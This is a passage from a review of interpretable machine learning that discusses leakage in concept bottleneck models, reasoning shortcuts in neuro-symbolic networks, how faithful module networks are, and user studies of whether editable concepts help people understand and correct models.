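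This defense covers what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage, in which the extra information must make up for what the concept list lacks and be separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. The opening example would meet both conditions if the model had an unnamed second number r, equal to 1 when c₂ is true and 0 otherwise, and answered "yes" when c₁ + r is above 0.5. The model would still be right in all four cases, and an expert could now set c₁ to its true value without erasing the information about c₂, which is in r.

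To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = the average loss for the answer when every listed concept has its true value.

The rest of the representation stays as the model computed it. Training thus rewards f for using the true concepts and rewards g for encoding any other information the task needs where corrections won't change it.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, trained with a large weight on the new term, had 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concepts. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck. The two predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting the concepts also improved the leaky model's answers, but did not improve those of several leaky designs trained without the new term.

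With the new term, the leaky model also seemed to rely on much the same concepts as the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models and found that 4.3 of them matched on average. Without the new term, only 2.0 matched. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5.

This is good evidence that extra information need not spoil corrections. It doesn't justify the leakage in the opening example, where the hint is in the concept's own value and correcting that value removes it. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make a model insensitive to corrections when the list of concepts is incomplete, and leaves two safety concerns unanswered. A leaky model may respond badly to corrections when conditions change, and it may learn shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by its background. Espinosa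 Zarlenga regards shortcuts as a problem for neural networks in general. That may be true, but the background experiment by Koh and colleagues suggested that a bottleneck can offer some protection against them. Adding unnamed numbers taken straight from the image could remove that protection.

The case for interpretability is weaker than the case for corrections. Even when the five largest weights match, 500 smaller ones together can matter more, and Espinosa Zarlenga didn't test whether people could explain the model's answers. Barbiero and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, use a stricter definition, under which an answer is interpretable in terms of a set of concepts only if nothing outside the set provides further information about the answer. A model with 500 unnamed numbers doesn't meet this condition.

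Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining the model's answer with explaining the right answer. If f is linear and receives only 22 hard concepts, a person can reproduce every answer it gives, including the wrong ones. When an answer is wrong, the concepts can't explain why the bird belongs to a different species. With the leaky model, a person is more likely to get the right species but can't tell from the named concepts alone how the model arrived at it.

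## Do supplied rules or modules make a network readable?

An ordinary concept bottleneck needs labels for its concepts. A teacher can avoid much of this labelling by supplying only rules or modules that specify how the concepts fit together. A rule connects concepts to answers, for example "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A module is a part of the network with an assigned job, such as finding the dogs in a photograph. Rules and modules come with names that people can read, unlike structure without human meaning, such as sparse weights. But training often checks only the final answer, so the network may never learn what those names refer to.

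### Training with a rule

Researchers call a network combined with logical rules neuro-symbolic. The network reads an input x and gives a probability p(c | x) to each combination of concepts c. One way to add a rule is the semantic loss,

L = −log Σ p(c | x),

where the sum covers every combination that the rule allows for the right answer. Suppose the input is a handwritten 2 next to a handwritten 3, and the right answer is their sum, 5. The network gives the left image a probability of 0.6 for "2" and 0.4 for "3", and the right image 0.7 for "3" and 0.3 for "2". The combination 2 and 3 has a probability of 0.42, and 3 and 2 has 0.12. The loss is −log 0.54, or about 0.62. It falls to zero if the network becomes certain of 2 and 3, but also if it becomes certain of 3 and 2.

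*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, compares this penalty, the semantic loss, with a rule layer like the one in DeepProbLog. A rule layer computes the answer from the concepts, so it would give the sum 5 a probability of 0.54 here and could never give an answer that contradicts the digits. With the semantic loss, the network predicts the sum separately and the rule is used only during training, so the predicted sum may disagree with the predicted digits on new images. A rule layer is easier to check because anyone can follow the step from digits to sum.

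### A correct rule that leaves the meaning open

Marconato and Teso (2023) note in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that people often expect concepts to be easier to understand when a model complies with a rule. This expectation can fail even when the rule is correct. For example, a network might be given the rule of addition and shown pairs of handwritten digits, but learn only from their sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. It could get every sum right while reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

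| Image | Correct reading | Wrong reading | Another wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum for 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Sum for 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The first two sums determine how the network must read 0 and 1. The other two only require that if it reads a 2 as k, it reads a 3 as 5 − k and a 4 as 6 − k. Since k can be any whole number from 0 to 5, five wrong readings fit the sums as well as the correct one, assuming the network reads each image separately. If it processes both images together, it can read the same digit differently in different pairs, and 84 readings fit. More photographs of the same four pairs wouldn't rule out the wrong readings.

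Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. The model fits the training answers as well as possible, but its concepts don't have their intended meanings. This differs from leakage because here a concept's name can be wrong.

Marconato and colleagues give a more worrying example. A car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights always stops when it should, even if the training data contain every combination of the two. But when somebody is crossing the road, it wrongly gives a red light as the reason for stopping. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, it may drive at pedestrians. A proof that the car "always stops for pedestrians" would have the same weakness, because it would only cover what the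 network labels as a pedestrian.

### When shortcuts arise, and how often

To count the readings that fit, let g be a true combination of concepts and α(g) the combination that the network reports. A reading α fits if

rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data.

The correct reading always fits, and any other reading α that fits is a shortcut. The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations in the training data, what else training rewards, and which readings the network can learn.

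Suppose the rule gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Two of the four combinations give each answer, so the network can read each combination as either of the two that give the same answer, and 2⁴ = 16 readings fit. With three bits, and a rule that checks whether the number of ones is odd, 4⁸ = 65,536 readings fit, and only one of them is correct. But if the network has to read all three bits with the same function, only the correct reading fits, because swapping 0 and 1 everywhere would change an odd number of ones to an even number.

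These counts only show which shortcuts are possible, so Marconato and colleagues also measured how often networks learn them. They trained networks on the three-bit task and on sums of handwritten digits, using DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The training data included every combination, and they kept 30 nearly optimal runs for each method. Every run learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, and between 83% and 100% did on the sums. When they made the networks process each concept independently, no run learned a shortcut on either task.

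That remedy works only if the network can separate the concepts, and it also depends on the training data. In another experiment, the networks processed each digit separately but were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. They predicted the sums well but misidentified almost all the digits.

### Which remedies work

Several remedies would work in the example with four sums. Adding a fifth sum, 3 + 3 = 6, would determine how the network must read 3, and therefore 2 and 4. Training on products as well as sums would also work, because a pair with sum 5 and product 6 must be 2 and 3 in some order, a pair with sum 6 and product 8 must be 2 and 4, and only 2 appears in both pairs. Labeling 2 directly would also be enough if the network reads each image separately.

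Another option is to reward the network for keeping enough information to redraw the images. In all five wrong readings in the example, two different digits have the same name, which makes redrawing harder. This remedy can't rule out a reading that only swaps names.

Marconato and colleagues tried several remedies on the 16 pairs. The table gives F1 scores for the digits, out of 100. The "spread penalty" encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often.

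| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Spread penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and spread penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough. Even with concept labels, a flexible network can fit the labeled cases and still misidentify the concepts in others. But both methods that scored near 100 needed concept labels to do so. The semantic loss scored lower, probably because its separate output for the sum gives the network more freedom.

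Training on a second task worked better when one was available. On three pairs of digits, networks trained only on sums got essentially no digits right, while those trained on both sums and products scored 98 to 100. But a teacher may not have a second task that separates the concepts so clearly.

The most realistic test used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The last model in this table is a concept bottleneck with some extra unnamed concepts and no rules.

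| Model | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With spread penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Bottleneck without rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. The labels were poor for some concepts that matter for turning left, and the network still merged different situations in those cases. The bottleneck recognised the concepts at least as well as any model with rules. On this task, the labels therefore contributed much more to the meaning of the concepts than the rules did.

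### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work makes it easier to find shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules and treats finding readings as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a sudoku that may have more than one solution. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a program that can certify that a set of rules leaves only the intended reading, and another that estimates the number of shortcuts. They also report that He and Li (2025) proved that a network can learn the right concepts from answers alone only if the corresponding constraint problem has a single solution.

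A quick check for symmetry is to swap two concept names and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut, but shortcuts can also exist when no swap works. The example with four sums has no such swap but has five shortcuts.

Newer remedies need fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) give the network a few labeled examples of each concept and make it classify new inputs by their similarity to those examples. They prove that this can rule out as many shortcuts as labeling everything, provided the concepts form separate clusters in the network's representation. A large pretrained model could also supply the labels, but the overview warns that such models still get basic concepts wrong.

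Another approach is to detect the shortcuts that remain. If several networks predict the answers equally well but disagree about a concept, the answers alone don't determine its meaning. In the example, one network might read a 2 as 3 and another as 4. Averaging their readings would give an uncertain result, so the user would know not to trust that concept. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, however, because the networks may all have learned the same one.

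Researchers had tested only four of the overview's ten remedies on the real driving task, including concept labels and the method with a few examples. None of the four prevented all shortcuts.

### Modules with assigned jobs

A neural module network turns a question or statement into a small program whose steps are learned modules. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

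The find module should give a high probability to every box in the photograph that contains a dog, and the filter module should keep only the boxes with black dogs. A person can read the program and look at the boxes after each step. Simard and colleagues recommend a similar division into named parts, but here the modules usually learn together from the final answer.

The modules can then divide the work differently than their names suggest. If a photograph has three dogs, two of them black, a program that counts black dogs should use its "find" module to locate all three and its "filter" module to keep the two black ones. But "find" might return only the two black dogs and "filter" might pass them on unchanged, and the program would still answer 2.

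Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules did their assigned jobs. One task was to judge whether a sentence correctly described two photographs. The researchers gave the network the correct program for each sentence, so that a wrong program couldn't cause the errors. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have returned, and the researchers used an F1 score to measure how well the network's boxes overlapped with them. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the network had to choose from boxes proposed by another model. They call this score faithfulness, but it measures whether a module's output matches its name, and they didn't change the outputs to see the effect.

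| Network | Accuracy | F1 for module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules, flexible counting | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, counting by adding probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Modules, restricted counting | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with find and filter trained on labeled boxes first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with unrelated words hidden as well | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counting module had access to the visual features of the boxes, so it could do part of the work meant for the find and filter modules. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though the find module had returned meaningless probabilities. Adding the probabilities instead prevents this, but twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each would count as one object. The restricted module had fewer than 300 parameters and learned to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes.

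Training with labeled boxes from another dataset improved the modules without reducing accuracy. Hiding unrelated words also helped, because a language model's representation of "car" in "red car" may already contain the information that the car is red. The find module could then locate red cars by itself, making the filter module redundant. Even the best network scored far below 0.89, and its modules worked better for common objects, with an average score of 0.71 for finding dogs but 0.05 for safety pins.

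Subramanian and colleagues also tested modules that answer questions about a text. Extra supervision for some modules reduced the error in their outputs from 11.2 to 6.5, where 0 is perfect, and slightly improved the answers. In a version trained without correct programs, they added a module that could extract an answer directly. This raised the F1 score for answers from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules' outputs worse, because the network learned to bypass the readable steps.

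Modules that did their jobs coped better with new questions about text. The researchers trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Extra supervision raised the F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3. For photographs, however, the network whose modules matched their names worst tended to do best on new kinds of program.

### Expert knowledge in the choice of architecture

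People can also use what they know to choose between network designs. *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge* (Zhang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) does this for networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA or RNA. Proteins often bind to short patterns called motifs, which biologists describe by the probability of each of the four letters at each position. Filters in the first layer of these networks slide along a sequence and respond to short patterns, so a filter may learn a motif.

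To score interpretability, Zhang and colleagues convert each filter into letter probabilities and compare them with a known motif. At each position, the distance is

D = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is a letter's probability in the motif and q its probability in the filter. If the motif has A with probability 0.7 and the other letters with 0.1 each, an identical filter has a distance of 0 and one that treats all letters equally has 0.45. They average this over the motif's positions, take the filter and alignment that match best, and average over all known motifs. The search then looks for a design that minimises

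prediction loss + λ × average distance.

In a test with 216 designs and simulated DNA, values of λ between 0.1 and 1 gave networks that predicted well and had filters close to the known motif. Smaller values gave less recognisable filters, and larger values gave worse predictions. Filters 14 letters long did best on accuracy alone, while filters 20 letters long did best on the motif score, probably because a longer filter can hold a complete motif.

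By itself, the score measures only agreement with what biologists already knew. A filter could match a motif perfectly even if later layers ignored it, and the score doesn't measure whether a biologist understands the predictions. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the search helped with motifs it hadn't been given. They simulated DNA with motifs for three proteins and used only two of the motifs in the search. They then compared 100 networks with the chosen designs against 100 others that predicted equally well. The chosen networks' filters also matched the omitted motif better, whichever of the three it was. The search had therefore found designs that make motifs easier to read in general, at least when the omitted pattern is of the same kind as the known ones.

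The researchers found something similar in real data on proteins that bind to RNA. For the protein U2AF2, the search used a motif measured outside living cells. The matching filter learned this motif and also the letters AG, which mark a nearby site where cells cut RNA. Biologists already knew about that site, but the supplied motif didn't include it. Filters for three other proteins also contained extra patterns, which the researchers did not test in the laboratory.

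## Do supplied concepts help people understand or correct a model?

In most of the correction experiments described so far, a program replaced the model's concept values with the true ones. A person has to notice that a value is wrong, make the effort to change it, and decide whether to believe the model's new answer. Only a study with real users can show how well people do this.

A study of supplied concepts can test whether people can predict the model's output for a new case, notice its errors, correct those errors, and make better decisions with the model than alone. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, someone may predict exactly what a model will answer without noticing that the answer is wrong.

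Beating unaided people is also a weak test of an explanation. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and a model 80%. She can gain five percentage points by copying the model without understanding it. But if their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 5% of cases (0.25 × 0.20), so she would be right 95% of the time if she always knew which to believe. A good explanation should raise her accuracy from 80% toward 95%.

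Whether people like an explanation, or feel that they understand it, is a separate question.

### Apartment prices

The largest experiments on this question, also from Microsoft Research, tested models with visible weights rather than concept bottlenecks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two models predicted the same rounded price for nearly all of them, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

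The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others first guessed what the model would predict and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two weights predicted the model best. People who could see all eight predicted it worst, behind even those who saw none.

Being able to predict the model didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Both groups would have done better, on average, if they had accepted their model's price.

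The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone and did not adjust for the unusual combination, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to compute the weight of advice,

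|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. It made no significant difference whether people had the simple visible model or the complex hidden one. But this time, seeing the weights didn't make people worse at correcting the overpriced apartment.

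Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't, but this difference disappeared when people were warned. The result fits the distraction explanation and suggests two easy remedies, flagging unusual cases and asking people for their own estimate first.

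The researchers had found the overpriced apartment by looking at the weights, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Seeing the weights did help them discover a mistake, but they were experts searching for one in advance, not users dealing with one case after another. Lipton's asthma example is closer to the experts' situation. A doctor who reviewed the pneumonia model before the hospital used it might notice the strange weight on asthma, while a doctor with a patient waiting might not.

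Having few features may also help people only to predict a model's output. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could tell which of two models was more accurate, and found no evidence that the number of features mattered.

### How many concepts can people handle?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that score each kind of scene by adding up a weight for each concept in a picture. For example, a bed counts strongly toward "bedroom" and a coffee table against it. They recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person looked at ten pictures, ticked the concepts they saw, and chose which of four kinds of scene the model had predicted. The page updated the score for each scene as they ticked. A comparison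 group saw ten example pictures for each kind of scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

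Guessing would give 25% in the last column. With longer lists, people took more time and missed a larger share of the concepts. They predicted the model's answers only slightly better than people who had seen examples, and scores varied so much within each group that the difference may be due to chance. The study used only pictures for which the true concepts led to the model's answer, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have been right every time. The errors came from people misjudging what was in the picture.

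Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on people's preferences. Given a choice of lists with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and told how often each list explained the model correctly, 82% of people chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. But people predicted the model's output about as well with 8 concepts as with 32, and the study didn't test them with more, so it doesn't show at what length a list becomes useless.

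It does show that the concept lists in common use are impractical to check in full. The bird bottleneck by Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts, and two older methods for explaining trained networks use 660 and 1,197. If people worked at the same speed as they did with 32 concepts, checking 112 would take almost three minutes per picture, and checking 1,197 would take nearly half an hour. Some bottlenecks that get their concepts from a language model have thousands.

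When the list of concepts is long, a program can show only those that contributed most to an answer. This makes the explanation quick to read, but the user has to trust that the hidden concepts don't matter.

### Emails and sparrows

Neither of these studies let people change a model's concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether a bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. They expected the emails to be a familiar task with vague concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", and the birds to be an unfamiliar task with clear ones, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each bottleneck had only six concepts, partly because of Ramaswamy and colleagues'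 findings.

Everyone classified ten items without being told whether their answers were right. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group worked without the model, one saw the model's answer, one saw the answer and the six concepts, and one could also click a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the answer changed. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten.

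| Support | Emails: correct | Emails: odds ratio | Birds: correct | Birds: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – | 73% | – |
| Answer only | 81% | 1.44 | 79% | 1.42 |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 1.75 | 82% | 1.85 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 1.65 | 83% | 1.98 |

The odds ratio compares each group with the people who worked alone. If someone is right 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.98 means these odds nearly double, after allowing for differences between people and between items.

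All three kinds of support helped with the emails. With the birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. But these groups did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer in either experiment. They scored two to four points higher each time, so a small benefit is possible. Even people with editable concepts scored only about three points above the 80% they would have got by copying the model.

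The averages don't show that people handled the model's mistakes differently with emails than with birds. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw the concepts. People working alone did about as well as those who saw the concepts, so the concepts seem to have kept people from accepting the model's wrong answers. With the birds, people who saw the concepts accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, but they were more often right when the model was right.

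### When people changed the concepts

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The others mostly changed concepts that the model had detected wrongly. With the birds, people switched 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones. With the emails, they switched 22% and 9%. Most of the model's concept errors therefore remained.

Correcting concepts was associated with better decisions about birds but not about emails. People identified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed at least one concept, and 79% when they hadn't. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who could edit concepts but never did, the rest of that group identified 86% of the birds correctly, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer. The p-value for this difference was 0.049, just below the usual threshold of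 0.05.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in this comparison. People who chose to edit concepts may have been more motivated than the rest, while the group that saw only answers still included its least motivated members. The researchers respond that leaving out the same kind of people made no comparable difference with the emails. This is reasonable, but effort may matter more when the birds are unfamiliar.

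They attribute the difference between the tasks to the vagueness of the email concepts and people's confidence in their own judgment of emails. Their supplementary results suggest another reason: even perfect corrections could barely improve the email model. When its final part was given the true concept labels, it classified about 93% of test emails correctly, compared with 92.3% when it used the model's own concept predictions. The bird model rose from 81.4% to 100%, so setting the concepts correctly could fix almost any mistake.

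Some of the concept names may also have confused people. The researchers renamed several concepts to make them easier to understand, but the detector shown as "crested head" had been trained on labels for a brown crown, and the one shown as "warm-colored eyebrow" on labels for the color of the nape (the back of the neck). A person who switched off "crested head" because the bird had no crest may have been overruling a correct detection of a brown crown.

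Showing concepts also gives people more chances to see the model fail. In an exploratory analysis of the bird task, wrong concepts seemed to make people more likely to reject a correct answer, but only if they couldn't edit the concepts, and the evidence for this is thin. Overall trust in the model, measured by a questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people who had edited concepts, the group that made the best decisions about birds, agreed less than people who saw only answers that the system could outperform a human novice.

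### Skin disease and blackjack

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran one of the few studies with experts. Twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology experience each classified ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The bottleneck model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of these photographs correctly. All the participants could change the concepts with sliders, and half of them also saw saliency maps.

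The doctors were right 78.3% of the time. This is better than the model, but nobody tested the doctors without it, so the study can't show whether the concepts helped. Seven of the twelve doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes in total, but only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, which is no real difference in such a small group.

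Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if a doctor moved a concept's slider once, to a value close to 0 or 1. By this definition, 48 of the 93 changes were corrections. In the other 45, the doctor chose a value in between or moved the same slider several times, probably to see how the model would react.

Furby and colleagues think that the sliders helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. When doctors left the concepts alone, their diagnosis matched the model's 82% of the time, although the model was right only 70% of the time. When they changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time. But doctors probably used the sliders when they already doubted the model, and that doubt, rather than the sliders, would explain the lower agreement. Agreeing with the model 70% of the time wouldn't necessarily show the right degree of trust either,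 because doctors could agree with it when it was wrong.

A larger experiment used the card game blackjack. Each of 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played one game alone and 14 with a model that recommended a move. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. Half the people had a model that was about 99% accurate, and the rest had one that was about 81% accurate because the researchers had trained it on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. This table shows how often people chose the best move, excluding those who also saw saliency maps.

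| What people saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, none changed | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, some changed | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Furby and colleagues found that seeing the concepts improved people's moves, with a p-value of 0.042 on a one-tailed test, which is a test only for improvement. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.08. Changing the concepts had no significant effect. The pattern in the table makes sense, since an accurate model leaves little to correct, but in each column there were only 13 people in each of the first two rows and another 13 in the last two rows combined.

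The doctors' changes generally made the concepts more accurate, as did people's changes to the inaccurate blackjack model. But the doctors' changes mostly failed to improve the model's diagnosis, and only the inaccurate blackjack model gave better answers afterwards. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models gave weight to different concepts than people did. If a doctor corrects the three concepts she considers important and the model relies on two others, its answer may stay wrong. Experiments with automatic corrections can easily miss this problem, because a program can keep going until it has corrected every concept.

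Furby and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are easier to interpret than ordinary networks. They point out that people made fewer changes as they gained experience and rated the explanations fairly well. Making fewer changes suggests that people had learned how the model behaved, but they may also have lost interest, as the researchers admit, and nobody had to predict what the model would do. The ratings are weak evidence because they differed little with and without concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with the accurate blackjack model gave its explanations 0.78 if they saw concepts and 0.74 if they saw only the recommended move.

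### How far the results carry

In every study with editable concepts, many people ignored the controls. Seeing concepts improved decisions by a few points at most in the two large experiments. The gain of about six points for the accurate blackjack model comes from two groups of 13 people.

Giving people more information had mixed effects on how well they caught mistakes. The apartment weights made people worse at it, the email concepts made them better, and the bird concepts made little difference unless people edited them. One possible explanation is that a weight such as $350,000 per bathroom describes the model in general, while a concept such as "time pressure" refers to the email on the screen. Checking the concept makes a person reread the email, whereas checking the weight can distract them from the apartment. No experiment has tested this directly, and the tasks differ in many other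 ways.

Bogani and colleagues tested concepts under favorable conditions. They removed senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts, and they chose photographs that showed all six features of the bird. There were only two possible answers. With 200 species, people would need more help, but they would also have to check many more concepts.

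The users also did not help choose the concepts. Simard and colleagues had in mind a teacher who builds the model, knows why each concept is there, and can add missing ones. The closest test of that is still the experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, described earlier, in which people who edited the words a classifier used understood it better than people who only labeled messages.

Furby and colleagues mention two experiments in which people had more control. In one, by Mysore and colleagues, people edited the concepts in a profile that a program used to recommend documents, which made the recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate. People know their own interests better than a model does, so they were well placed to correct the profile. In the other, by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, people removed misleading concepts from a bottleneck after the patterns in its data had changed. This worked better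 than removing concepts at random and almost as well as retraining the model. It also repaired the model itself, whereas a doctor who moves a slider changes only one diagnosis, and the model will make the same mistake with the next patient.

All of these models choose from a short list of answers, estimate a price or rank documents. A large language model writes text, and any sentence may contain a mistake. If such a model displayed 32 concepts for every word of a 500-word answer, a person working at the speed Ramaswamy and colleagues measured would need more than six hours to check them. A practical display would have to select a few concepts and a few places in the text, and the user would depend on that selection to reveal the mistake.
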